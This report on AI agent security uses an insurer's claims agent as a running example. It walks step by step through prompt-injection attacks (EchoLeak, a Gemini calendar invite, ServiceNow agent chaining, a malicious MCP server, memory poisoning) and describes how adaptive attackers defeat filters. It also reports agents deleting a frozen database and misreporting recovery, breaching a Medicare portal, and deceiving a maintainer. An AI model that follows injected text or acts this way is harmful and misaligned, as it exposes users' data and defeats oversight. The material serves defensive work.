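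Loose privacy settings can still stop real attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' maths test, the average overlap between stolen text and real questions fell from 50.9% to 1.0% at $\varepsilon = 8$, even though the membership bound guarantees almost no protection at that setting. The bound covers the worst possible attack, and most attacks are far weaker. But Feng and Tramèr built base models that produce that worst case, and the leakage they measured came close to the theoretical limit. They conclude that values above 8 are unsafe if the customer doesn't trust the model's publisher.

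### Cheaper protections

Removing duplicates takes little effort and is worth doing, especially before full fine-tuning. It doesn't protect a diagnosis mentioned in only one call, and it doesn't control who can ask about the calls that remain. Stopping early and using a smaller learning rate also helped in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests, but neither reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model. Their own method came close with little loss of accuracy. It penalises the model wherever its predictions are too much better than those of a model trained on other records. Unlike differential privacy, it offers no guarantee, and they didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

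Retrieval with permissions controls access directly, because the software fetches only the transcripts that the clerk on duty may read. If someone deletes a transcript from the database and the search index, later answers can't draw on it, though text already in the context window can still leak. The claims chatbot's document search also needs retrieval with permissions.

Fine-tuning would then only have to teach tone and format, and a few hundred good replies might be enough for that. The model is more likely to memorise each reply in a set that small, so the insurer would need to replace the names, policy numbers and diagnoses with invented ones before training.

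## How text an agent reads becomes an action it takes

The insurer's claims agent can look up any claim and email it to anyone. It also reads mail from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads for somebody else. The attacker needs only the address of the claims mailbox, not an account with the insurer or access to the agent.

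### From an attachment to an outgoing email

Suppose a claimant emails the insurer a PDF invoice. Below the list of treatments, the invoice contains a request to send the names and diagnoses of the clinic's other patients to an outside address. The request is in the same businesslike style as the rest of the invoice. A clerk who noticed it would ignore or report it.

The mail server checks who sent the message and scans it for spam and malware. The message passes because the claimant is a real customer using his own address, and the attachment contains only text. The program that runs the agent then opens the attachment and puts its text in the context window. File permissions allow this because reading attachments is part of the agent's job.

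The model now has the insurer's instructions, the email and the invoice in one block of text. Developers train models to carry out requests in their context window, so the paragraph about the other patients makes the model more likely to write a matching database lookup. If it does, the attack has worked, and none of the usual security checks applies to this step.

The surrounding program checks that the tool is on the agent's list and that the request has the right format. The database then checks the agent's account, which is allowed to read every claim. Neither check can show who wanted the lookup, because the request contains a tool's name and some values but no record of which sentence led to it. An account with narrower permissions would limit the loss, but it wouldn't stop the model from following the paragraph.

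Finally, the model writes an email to the outside address. The mail system accepts it because the agent is allowed to send email. The insurer routinely discusses diagnoses with clinics and claimants, so a filter that blocked every message containing medical details would also block much of the agent's legitimate work. The log shows a permitted lookup and email, both from the right account. Nobody stole a password or ran malicious code, and both actions would have been correct if a clerk with a good reason had asked for them.

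### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. The insurer's agent meets all three through its claims database, incoming attachments and outgoing email. A mailbox alone can meet them, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and sends replies.

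The third condition covers more than email. Willison says any tool that can load an image from the web or show the user a link meets it. The security firm Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to is a possible way out for data. The insurer's agent adds notes to claims. If claimants can read those notes on the website, the agent could leak another member's diagnosis without sending a message.

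These are the conditions for data theft, but an attacker may want something else. A claimant who wants the agent to approve his own claim only needs it to read his text and have a tool that changes claims. He doesn't need private data or a way to send it out.

The attacker's goal can also greatly affect how often an injection works. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in documents that models used to write compliance paperwork. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attempts to extract data succeeded 40% of the time and attempts to falsify the paperwork succeeded every time. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked data in 2% of trials, but the average success rate across all attack types was 10.7%, so at least one other type must have worked much more often. An insurer that tested its agent only for data theft could miss the attacks most likely to succeed.

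### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal a company's files through Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing one of its employees. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

The email did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched the employee's messages and files for relevant passages, and could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot put the most sensitive details from its context window into a web address and include that address in its answer. The employee's browser requested the address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything, although the victim did have to use Copilot.

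Microsoft had three safeguards that should have stopped it:

- **A classifier for injected prompts.** It missed the email because the instructions looked like an ordinary business request to the human recipient. They also asked for an answer that didn't mention the email, so the employee would have had no clue where the problem came from.
- **A filter that removed outside links from answers.** It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. Using the same notation for an image meant that the browser would load the address without a click.
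- **A browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites.** One approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the stolen data went out through Microsoft's own systems. Bing later played the same part in SearchLeak.

Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, so ordinary access control did not block it. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

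Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. TechRepublic reports its severity as 9.3 out of 10. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real company.

EchoLeak is a useful case because one email got past three separate safeguards, but it was less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest. They call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system, and write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the same type of attack on products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Slack, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. In a June 2025 post, he described EchoLeak as an extended variant of those attacks. Vendors usually fixed the earlier flaws by closing the route the data took, which leaves the model just as likely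 to follow the next injected instruction.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

The second case involved Gemini, Google's assistant, which can read a user's calendar and add events to it. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported a flaw that the security company Miggo had found. An attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday.

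To answer, Gemini read the relevant events, including the attacker's. Following the instructions in that event's description, it summarised the victim's meetings for a particular day and put the summary in a new event. Then it gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

Every step used a normal feature. Outsiders can send invitations, and Gemini may read its user's calendar and create events. The data stayed within Google Calendar, so a rule about approved websites, like the one in Copilot, would not have stopped the attack. TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026) reports that the researchers got past Gemini's defences with natural-language instructions. According to Android Authority, such instructions are hard for traditional security systems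 to detect because they aren't malicious code.

Google has since added protections against the attack. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach had already carried out a similar one, using a calendar invitation to make Gemini control smart-home devices. The abstract Schneier quotes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* describes 14 scenarios for attacking Gemini assistants through emails, invitations and shared documents.

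If someone copies an invoice's text into an insurer's claims record, an instruction in that text could stay there for weeks and take effect when a clerk asks the agent about the claim. The mail scanner will have approved the message containing the invoice long before then.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

NIST's taxonomy compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older web-form flaw. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls this comparison dangerous in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

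Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The developer gives the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as part of the command, no matter what the visitor types or how many times they try.

A language model has no boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts each token from everything in its context window. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He accepts that developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour the operator's instructions or putting markers around outside text, but they are trying to add a distinction that the technology doesn't make.

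David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The insurer's chatbot was an ordinary confused deputy, and taking the member's identity from the login session fixed that. The agent is harder to secure because it has to choose its actions after reading what strangers write. He advises assuming that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly. If the insurer can't tolerate the worst result, the job may not suit a language model.

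His argument explains why prompt injection is possible, but the insurer can't use it to predict how often it will work. That rate has to be measured, because a model could in principle learn the distinction so well that attacks almost never succeed.

### Why the number of tries matters

A single success rate for attacks on an agent can be misleading. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by CAISI, NIST's AI centre, tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After a team developed new attacks for that model, the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team hadn't used during development.

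CAISI also tried attacks with five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Some goals were much easier to achieve than others, which the average doesn't show. An attack that rarely works can still be the most serious if it deletes all the files in a store.

If every try has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

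$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 tries succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. At 0.2% per try, an attacker would need about 1,000 tries to reach the same chance. Even if a product detects 95% of attacks, as some claim to, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one past it in 14 tries. An attacker can send 200 emails to one insurer or one email to each of 200 insurers.

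Real tries aren't independent. Some situations may be easy to attack, while others may be almost immune, so repeating an attack there achieves little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one try, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The formula is therefore a rough guide for a few tries but can be badly wrong for many.

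### Results for newer models

Several developers and researchers now report results by number of tries. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. In the newest test, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI agents to search for attacks (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026).

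| Model | Test | Success on one try | Success over repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark in the Opus 5 system card | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's search | – | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 |
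| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind's search | – | 66% within 150, 90% within 320 |
| Kimi K3 | Google DeepMind's search | – | 95% within 150, 99% within 320 |

Results from different tests can't be used to rank the models, because a model's results depend heavily on the test. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a screen, 78.6% of attacks eventually succeeded without safeguards outside the model and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat reports that a different attack on Opus 4.8 as a coding agent succeeded on 7.03% of single tries without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Both figures are well above the 0.5% in the table.

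The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios are a fair sample, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of scenarios at the 95% confidence level. Opus 5's developer also ran the test.

Smaller and older models often do worse, but *INFUSE* (2026) found that newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. On average, 19.6% of its test runs ended with a compromised agent, with a rate of 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. An attack can also do damage without reaching its goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained injections.

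### What human attackers found

People can try approaches that a fixed benchmark leaves out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

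Across all models, attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, like the insurer's (4.8% of attempts), and least often against coding agents (2.5%). Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

Although the rate for Opus 4.5 was low, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. An insurer's agent that handles only a few kinds of task might resist attacks in all of them, or it might fail often in one.

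Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Few real attackers would know so much. But the rates average everyone's attempts, including poor ones, so they aren't an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve.

An attacker may be able to practise on a different model from the one he is targeting. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them succeeded against each of the other models, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, but the insurer won't see those failures if the attacker refines it on another model first.

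Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, now holds it regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower score in a later round doesn't necessarily mean a model has improved.

### Whether training answers the NCSC's argument

Developers train models to resist injections by showing them many attacks and rewarding them for continuing the user's task. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI automated the generation of attacks. The company trained an attacking model through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other, and then used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant.

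Another approach is to give the model separate input channels. The software puts the operator's instructions and outside text in different sections with reserved markers between them, and the model is trained to follow instructions only in the first section. This is more reliable than asking the model to ignore instructions in an attachment, because the software can enforce the boundary by removing any copies of the markers from outside text. But both sections still enter the model as one sequence, and only its training keeps it from obeying instructions in the second.

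Training has helped some models. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% on Opus 5. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash withstood 150 tries in 3% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 87%, though Argon is also a more capable model.

The gains don't always carry over to other tests. *GPT-Red* describes GPT-5.6 as highly robust to prompt injections, yet in the benchmark quoted by Schneier, attacks on its most capable version succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 tries, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Those figures come from Anthropic, a competitor, but they show why a developer's success against its own attacker isn't enough. Participants in the public competition also broke Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically against prompt injection but resisted attacks less well than the Claude and GPT models.

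A model's resistance also depends on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 agents each try up to 20 times to get a model to make a tool call unrelated to the user's request. The agents could see the scores of earlier attempts and share notes. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario. When Argon attacked itself, it withstood 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and 320 tries in 66%. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the figure for 320 tries would have been about 74%. The attackers probably improved as they learned what worked, so this calculation underestimates the danger of more tries here.

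Results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, show how much an attack's success rate can depend on the attacker's strength. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), injections succeeded in 1.5% of the runs in which the model encountered one. Google DeepMind's agents successfully attacked it in 99% of their scenarios. The two tests also used different tasks and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the attacker's strength doesn't explain the whole gap.

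Google DeepMind's test may exaggerate the danger to a deployed product. The researchers turned off the defences Google runs outside the model, and they tried to trigger harmless tool calls, which a model had no reason to refuse as dangerous. In a smaller test with malicious goals and those defences turned on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios, but that attacker was a weaker model and had only 25 tries per scenario.

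These results support much of the NCSC's argument. Training and separate channels can make an attack fail far more often, which David C never denied, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. An attack that failed can still succeed with a better attacker or a few hundred more tries.

They don't prove that prevention is impossible. Schneier writes that we know it is impossible in the general case, but a reader replied that the paper he linked to concerned jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and didn't prove this for injections. The reader accepted that models which process everything as one stream may always be possible to confuse, but suggested that a different architecture might not be. The NCSC's article is more careful and limits its claim to current language models.

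## Agent permissions, credentials, connected tools and memory

A hijacked agent can do only what its accounts and tools allow. If the insurer's claims agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, the insurer might lose one claim record or all of them, depending on how much access it gave the agent. Restricting that access also limits the damage when the agent makes a mistake on its own.

### Whose account the agent uses

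To use another system, a program presents a credential, such as a password or an access key, and the system checks what the credential's account is allowed to do. The insurer could give its claims agent a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Every run of the agent would share this account, so the account would need access to every claim that any run might involve. Alternatively, the agent could use the account of the clerk who gave it the task, with all of the clerk's rights.

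Both arrangements make the logs hard to interpret. Suppose the insurer learns that a member's diagnosis went to a stranger. With a service account, the log shows that the agent opened claim 48213 at 10:42 and sent an email at 10:43. It doesn't show whether a clerk requested the actions, an outsider's email triggered them or the model made a mistake. With a borrowed account, the log records the actions under the name of a clerk who may never have seen them, so an investigator could blame the wrong person.

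A better credential would name both the clerk and the agent and allow only what both may do, though standards for such agent identities are still in draft. Even then, the log would show who started the task but not which text led to the email. To find that out, the insurer would have to save the context window before each tool call. An investigator could then look for a planted instruction and rerun the model without that instruction to see whether it still writes the email. The saved text would contain members' medical details, so it would need as much protection as the claims.

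The claims agent often handles mail with no clerk involved, so it has no clerk's account to use. The insurer's software could instead create a credential for each incoming email, valid for a few minutes and for one claim. If the insurer holds 400,000 claims, a hijacked agent could then read one claim instead of all 400,000. The software must also check that the sender is the clinic or member on that claim, because otherwise an attacker could open any record by typing its claim number.

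### ServiceNow's agents and the administrator's rights

The insurer's chatbot can safely use a logged-in member's permissions, because a member who tricks it can reach only her own claims. But an agent that reads text written by other people may follow instructions in that text, using the permissions of whoever started the agent. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, demonstrated this in Now Assist, a set of agents from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle support requests.

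When a Now Assist agent can't finish a task, a coordinating program looks for another agent that can. According to AppOmni, this worked by default because the available language models supported it, agents in the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each newly published agent was visible to the rest of its team.

Costello's test used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that sorted support tickets and one that could read and change records. He created a user who could write tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As this user, he filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of another person's ticket into the new ticket, finding a more capable agent if necessary. When an administrator set the first agent to work on the ticket, it brought in the second. The second agent had the administrator's rights,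 so it read the private ticket and copied the text into the new one, where the low-level user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records to an outsider and to give a user an administrator's role.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended. It updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly, as The Hacker News (2025) also reported. It also emailed customers but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*.

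The agents gave the user the contents of a private ticket that the customer's access rules barred that user from reading. ServiceNow's reply is still accurate about each agent, since none exceeded the rights that the design gave it. To notice the risk of this disclosure, a customer would have had to understand how several default settings interacted. Costello argued that the feature should be off by default. That would be safer, but customers who buy the agents because they can work together would probably turn it on.

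Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem, but his article also recommends putting agents in separate teams. In his main test, that would have kept the ticket-sorting agent away from the one that copied the record. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it gains from publicising the risk, but ServiceNow didn't dispute the behaviour.

A stricter design would allow an action only if everyone whose text is in the context window could take it themselves. If $R_i$ is the set of actions that person $i$ may take, the agent may take only those in

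$$R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

The administrator could read the private ticket but the attacker couldn't, so this rule would have blocked the copy. It would also block much of the insurer's ordinary work. For example, a clinic that emails about a late payment isn't allowed to open the claims database, so the agent couldn't look up the claim to answer the email.

### Tools that other people supply

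An agent's tools are often programs that somebody else wrote. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. When the agent's software connects, the server sends a list with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The software puts this list in the model's context window and passes the model's tool requests to the server.

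A tool's description can therefore carry an injection. Suppose the insurer connects a tool that checks postcodes, and its description contains an instruction to include the member's claim history in every request. The model reads this instruction alongside the insurer's own tool descriptions, before any outsider has sent an email. The tool's server could also supply a harmless description when the insurer reviews the tool, then replace it with a malicious one a month later.

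A malicious server may not need to influence the model. The security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a server that let agents send email through the Postmark service, was stealing the emails. Its publisher had copied the code of Postmark's genuine server and released it under the same name on npm, a public library of JavaScript programs. Early versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher's own server. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates that version to September 17, 2025. Better resistance to injection would have made no difference, because the model's request and the confirmation it received were both normal.

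The number of victims is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the server, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed from npm. If that total is right, the server can't have had 1,500 downloads a week for long, and Koi's guess is probably too high. Koi, which sells a service that screens such packages, calls this the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

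The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this didn't remove it from computers that already had it. The insurer can pin each tool to a specific version and have someone read the changes before accepting an update. A change to a tool's description should count as an update. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the insurer can't pin its version and has to limit what data the agent sends there.

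### Instructions that stay in memory

Developers often give an agent a memory, which is a file or database where it saves notes. The software copies relevant notes into the context window of later sessions. Suppose an attacker emails an invoice containing an instruction to remember that a clinic's payment queries now go to a new address. If the agent saves this as a note, the instruction will reappear weeks later without the invoice, even if someone has deleted the email, and it will look like something the agent learned from its own work.

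Memory lets one successful attack produce many harmful actions. If an email plants a note that the agent reads in 300 sessions a day and obeys in 2% of them, the agent takes six harmful actions a day until someone notices. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a low success rate per email can understate the risk from an agent with memory.

Agents can also leave instructions for later runs outside their own memory. During tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub. The messages explained how to reuse accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Text from one run changed what other runs did, although this wasn't memory poisoning, because no outsider planted the messages.

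A planted note affects only one claim if the insurer keeps separate notes for each claim, but it can affect every claim if all sessions share the notes. Recording which email each note came from would let the insurer find and remove every note a malicious sender had added.

Saved files can also expose credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file, containing 2,539 passwords, keys and other secrets. In nearly half of 1,105 affected projects, Claude had helped write the change that touched the file. Scanners often missed the secrets because they look for the distinctive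 format of an access key, and a password in a command can be an ordinary word.

### Damage with no attacker

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* described a coding assistant that repeatedly exposed a company's passwords while doing its job. The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product observed the sessions, and no independent source confirms it.

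A quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a file containing an access key for GitLab, a code storage service. The file also held passwords for live systems and credentials for a human resources system and a business data service. The assistant read the whole file in each of 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to the outside service that ran the model. When a new copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant printed all the computer's environment variables, settings that programs share, and exposed more passwords, which it then recommended replacing.

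The passwords went to an AI provider, and TechRadar mentions no misuse of them. NordLayer's expert blames the incident on agents not retaining rules between sessions. The project's instructions were at least as much of a problem, because they directed the assistant to a file full of passwords when it needed only one key.

TechRadar's report includes a second incident, in which an agent supposedly bypassed company restrictions. An employee's assistant couldn't open internal documents through the company's MCP connection, so the employee asked whether a new access key would work instead, and it did. The employee proposed the bypass, which worked because the company had restricted one connection but not the other.

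An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a test by Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had frozen changes to the project, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself.

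When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text. The deletion was possible because the agent, though working on development, could also change the live database, and the freeze didn't remove that ability. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases to "prevent this categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware).

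### Developers' own agents on outside systems

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the model had difficulty finding the information, it got past the portal's restrictions, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for this and for its models' unauthorised access to other Australian government websites.

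OpenAI's first notice to Services Australia was late and apparently wrong on one point. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 but didn't email the agency until September 10, and then used an address for tip-offs from the public. In that email, OpenAI reported no evidence of access to credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Organisations therefore need their own logs of what outside agents do in their systems.

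AISI's incident happened during hacking tests, in which it gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network and tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. In the most serious sequence, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

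The test conditions were very different from those of a commercial product. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, and some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still broke the rules. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. A rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would do such things while answering claims emails.

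OpenAI's case is closer to ordinary office work, because the model was working on a research question instead of a hacking challenge. But this model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. Such behaviour may also be rare. Information Age reports that OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, although it may have missed other incidents.

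### What least privilege would have prevented

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights that its job requires. The table applies this rule to the cases above.

| Case | What narrower rights would have prevented | What they would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow's agents | Copying the private ticket, if the agents could open only the ticket they were sorting | The attacker's text influencing how the agent sorted that ticket |
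| postmark-mcp | Nothing in the reported theft | The hidden copies, because the tool needed the right to send email |
| Coding assistant | Exposure of production and human resources passwords, if only the GitLab key was within reach | Exposure of the GitLab key itself |
| Replit's agent | Deletion of the live database | Deletion of development data that the agent needed to change |
| Medicare portal | The model's contact with the portal, if it could read only saved copies of web pages | The flaw in the portal, which other visitors could have used |
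| AISI's tests | Most contact with real people, if the agents could only download approved tools | Misuse of any outside site that the agents needed |

OpenAI has since made the change in the Medicare row. IT-Online reports that OpenAI's research environments now block live internet access and supply web pages from stored copies. AISI is building finer network controls into its tests.

Limiting an agent's permissions protects a system only if the agent can't get hold of a credential with broader permissions. The coding assistant found more passwords by searching the computer it was running on, and in the documents case a new access key gave access to what the official connection had blocked. The insurer should run its claims agent on a machine that holds no other credentials, and treat the permissions of every other agent the claims agent can call on as the claims agent's own.

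Least privilege also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a right it needs. If the insurer lets the claims agent approve payments, the agent can approve false claims as well as valid ones. The insurer could require a clerk's approval for claims above $500, but a fraudster could then submit several claims for $450. A limit on the total that the agent may approve for each member would reduce the loss, but the agent could still pay false claims below that limit.

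## Defences against manipulated agents and what they cost

Least privilege limits the harm a hijacked agent can do, but the insurer's claims agent still has to read strangers' emails, open claims and send replies. Some defences train the model or add a filter to recognise injected instructions. Others restrict what the agent can do if an injection works.

### Recognising injected instructions

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, so they learn little about how it would perform against an attacker who changes approach when the first one fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against such attackers, using automated search and more than 500 human testers. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users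 from getting harmful answers, and the rest mainly target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark where text came from, or repeat the user's request after it | Above 95% for each |
| RPO | Adds an instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
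| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

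The defences can't be ranked from these figures because the benchmarks differ. The contrast with fixed attacks is clearer, since those had succeeded against Meta SecAlign only 2% of the time on AgentDojo. This benchmark gives agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and plants injections in what they read.

One objection is that these attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the insurer would lack. They had plenty of computing time, and when they attacked a filter, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each try, whereas the stranger would see at most a reply.

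Those advantages explain only part of the result. MELON failed 76% of the time even when the attackers knew nothing about it. The human testers had limited information and feedback, but as a large group they collectively succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated. If a developer has published a filter, attackers can also practise on their own copy.

The study shows that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but not how many injections in the insurer's mail a filter would stop. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The insurer should use one, but shouldn't give the agent more access because of it.

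Some newer filters also check an agent's proposed actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or don't match the user's request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in this mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the mode off, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The test provides better evidence about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where automatic review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

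The attacks in that test were also fixed in advance, and their developers had optimised them against an older Claude model. When Apollo Research, a safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, the classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

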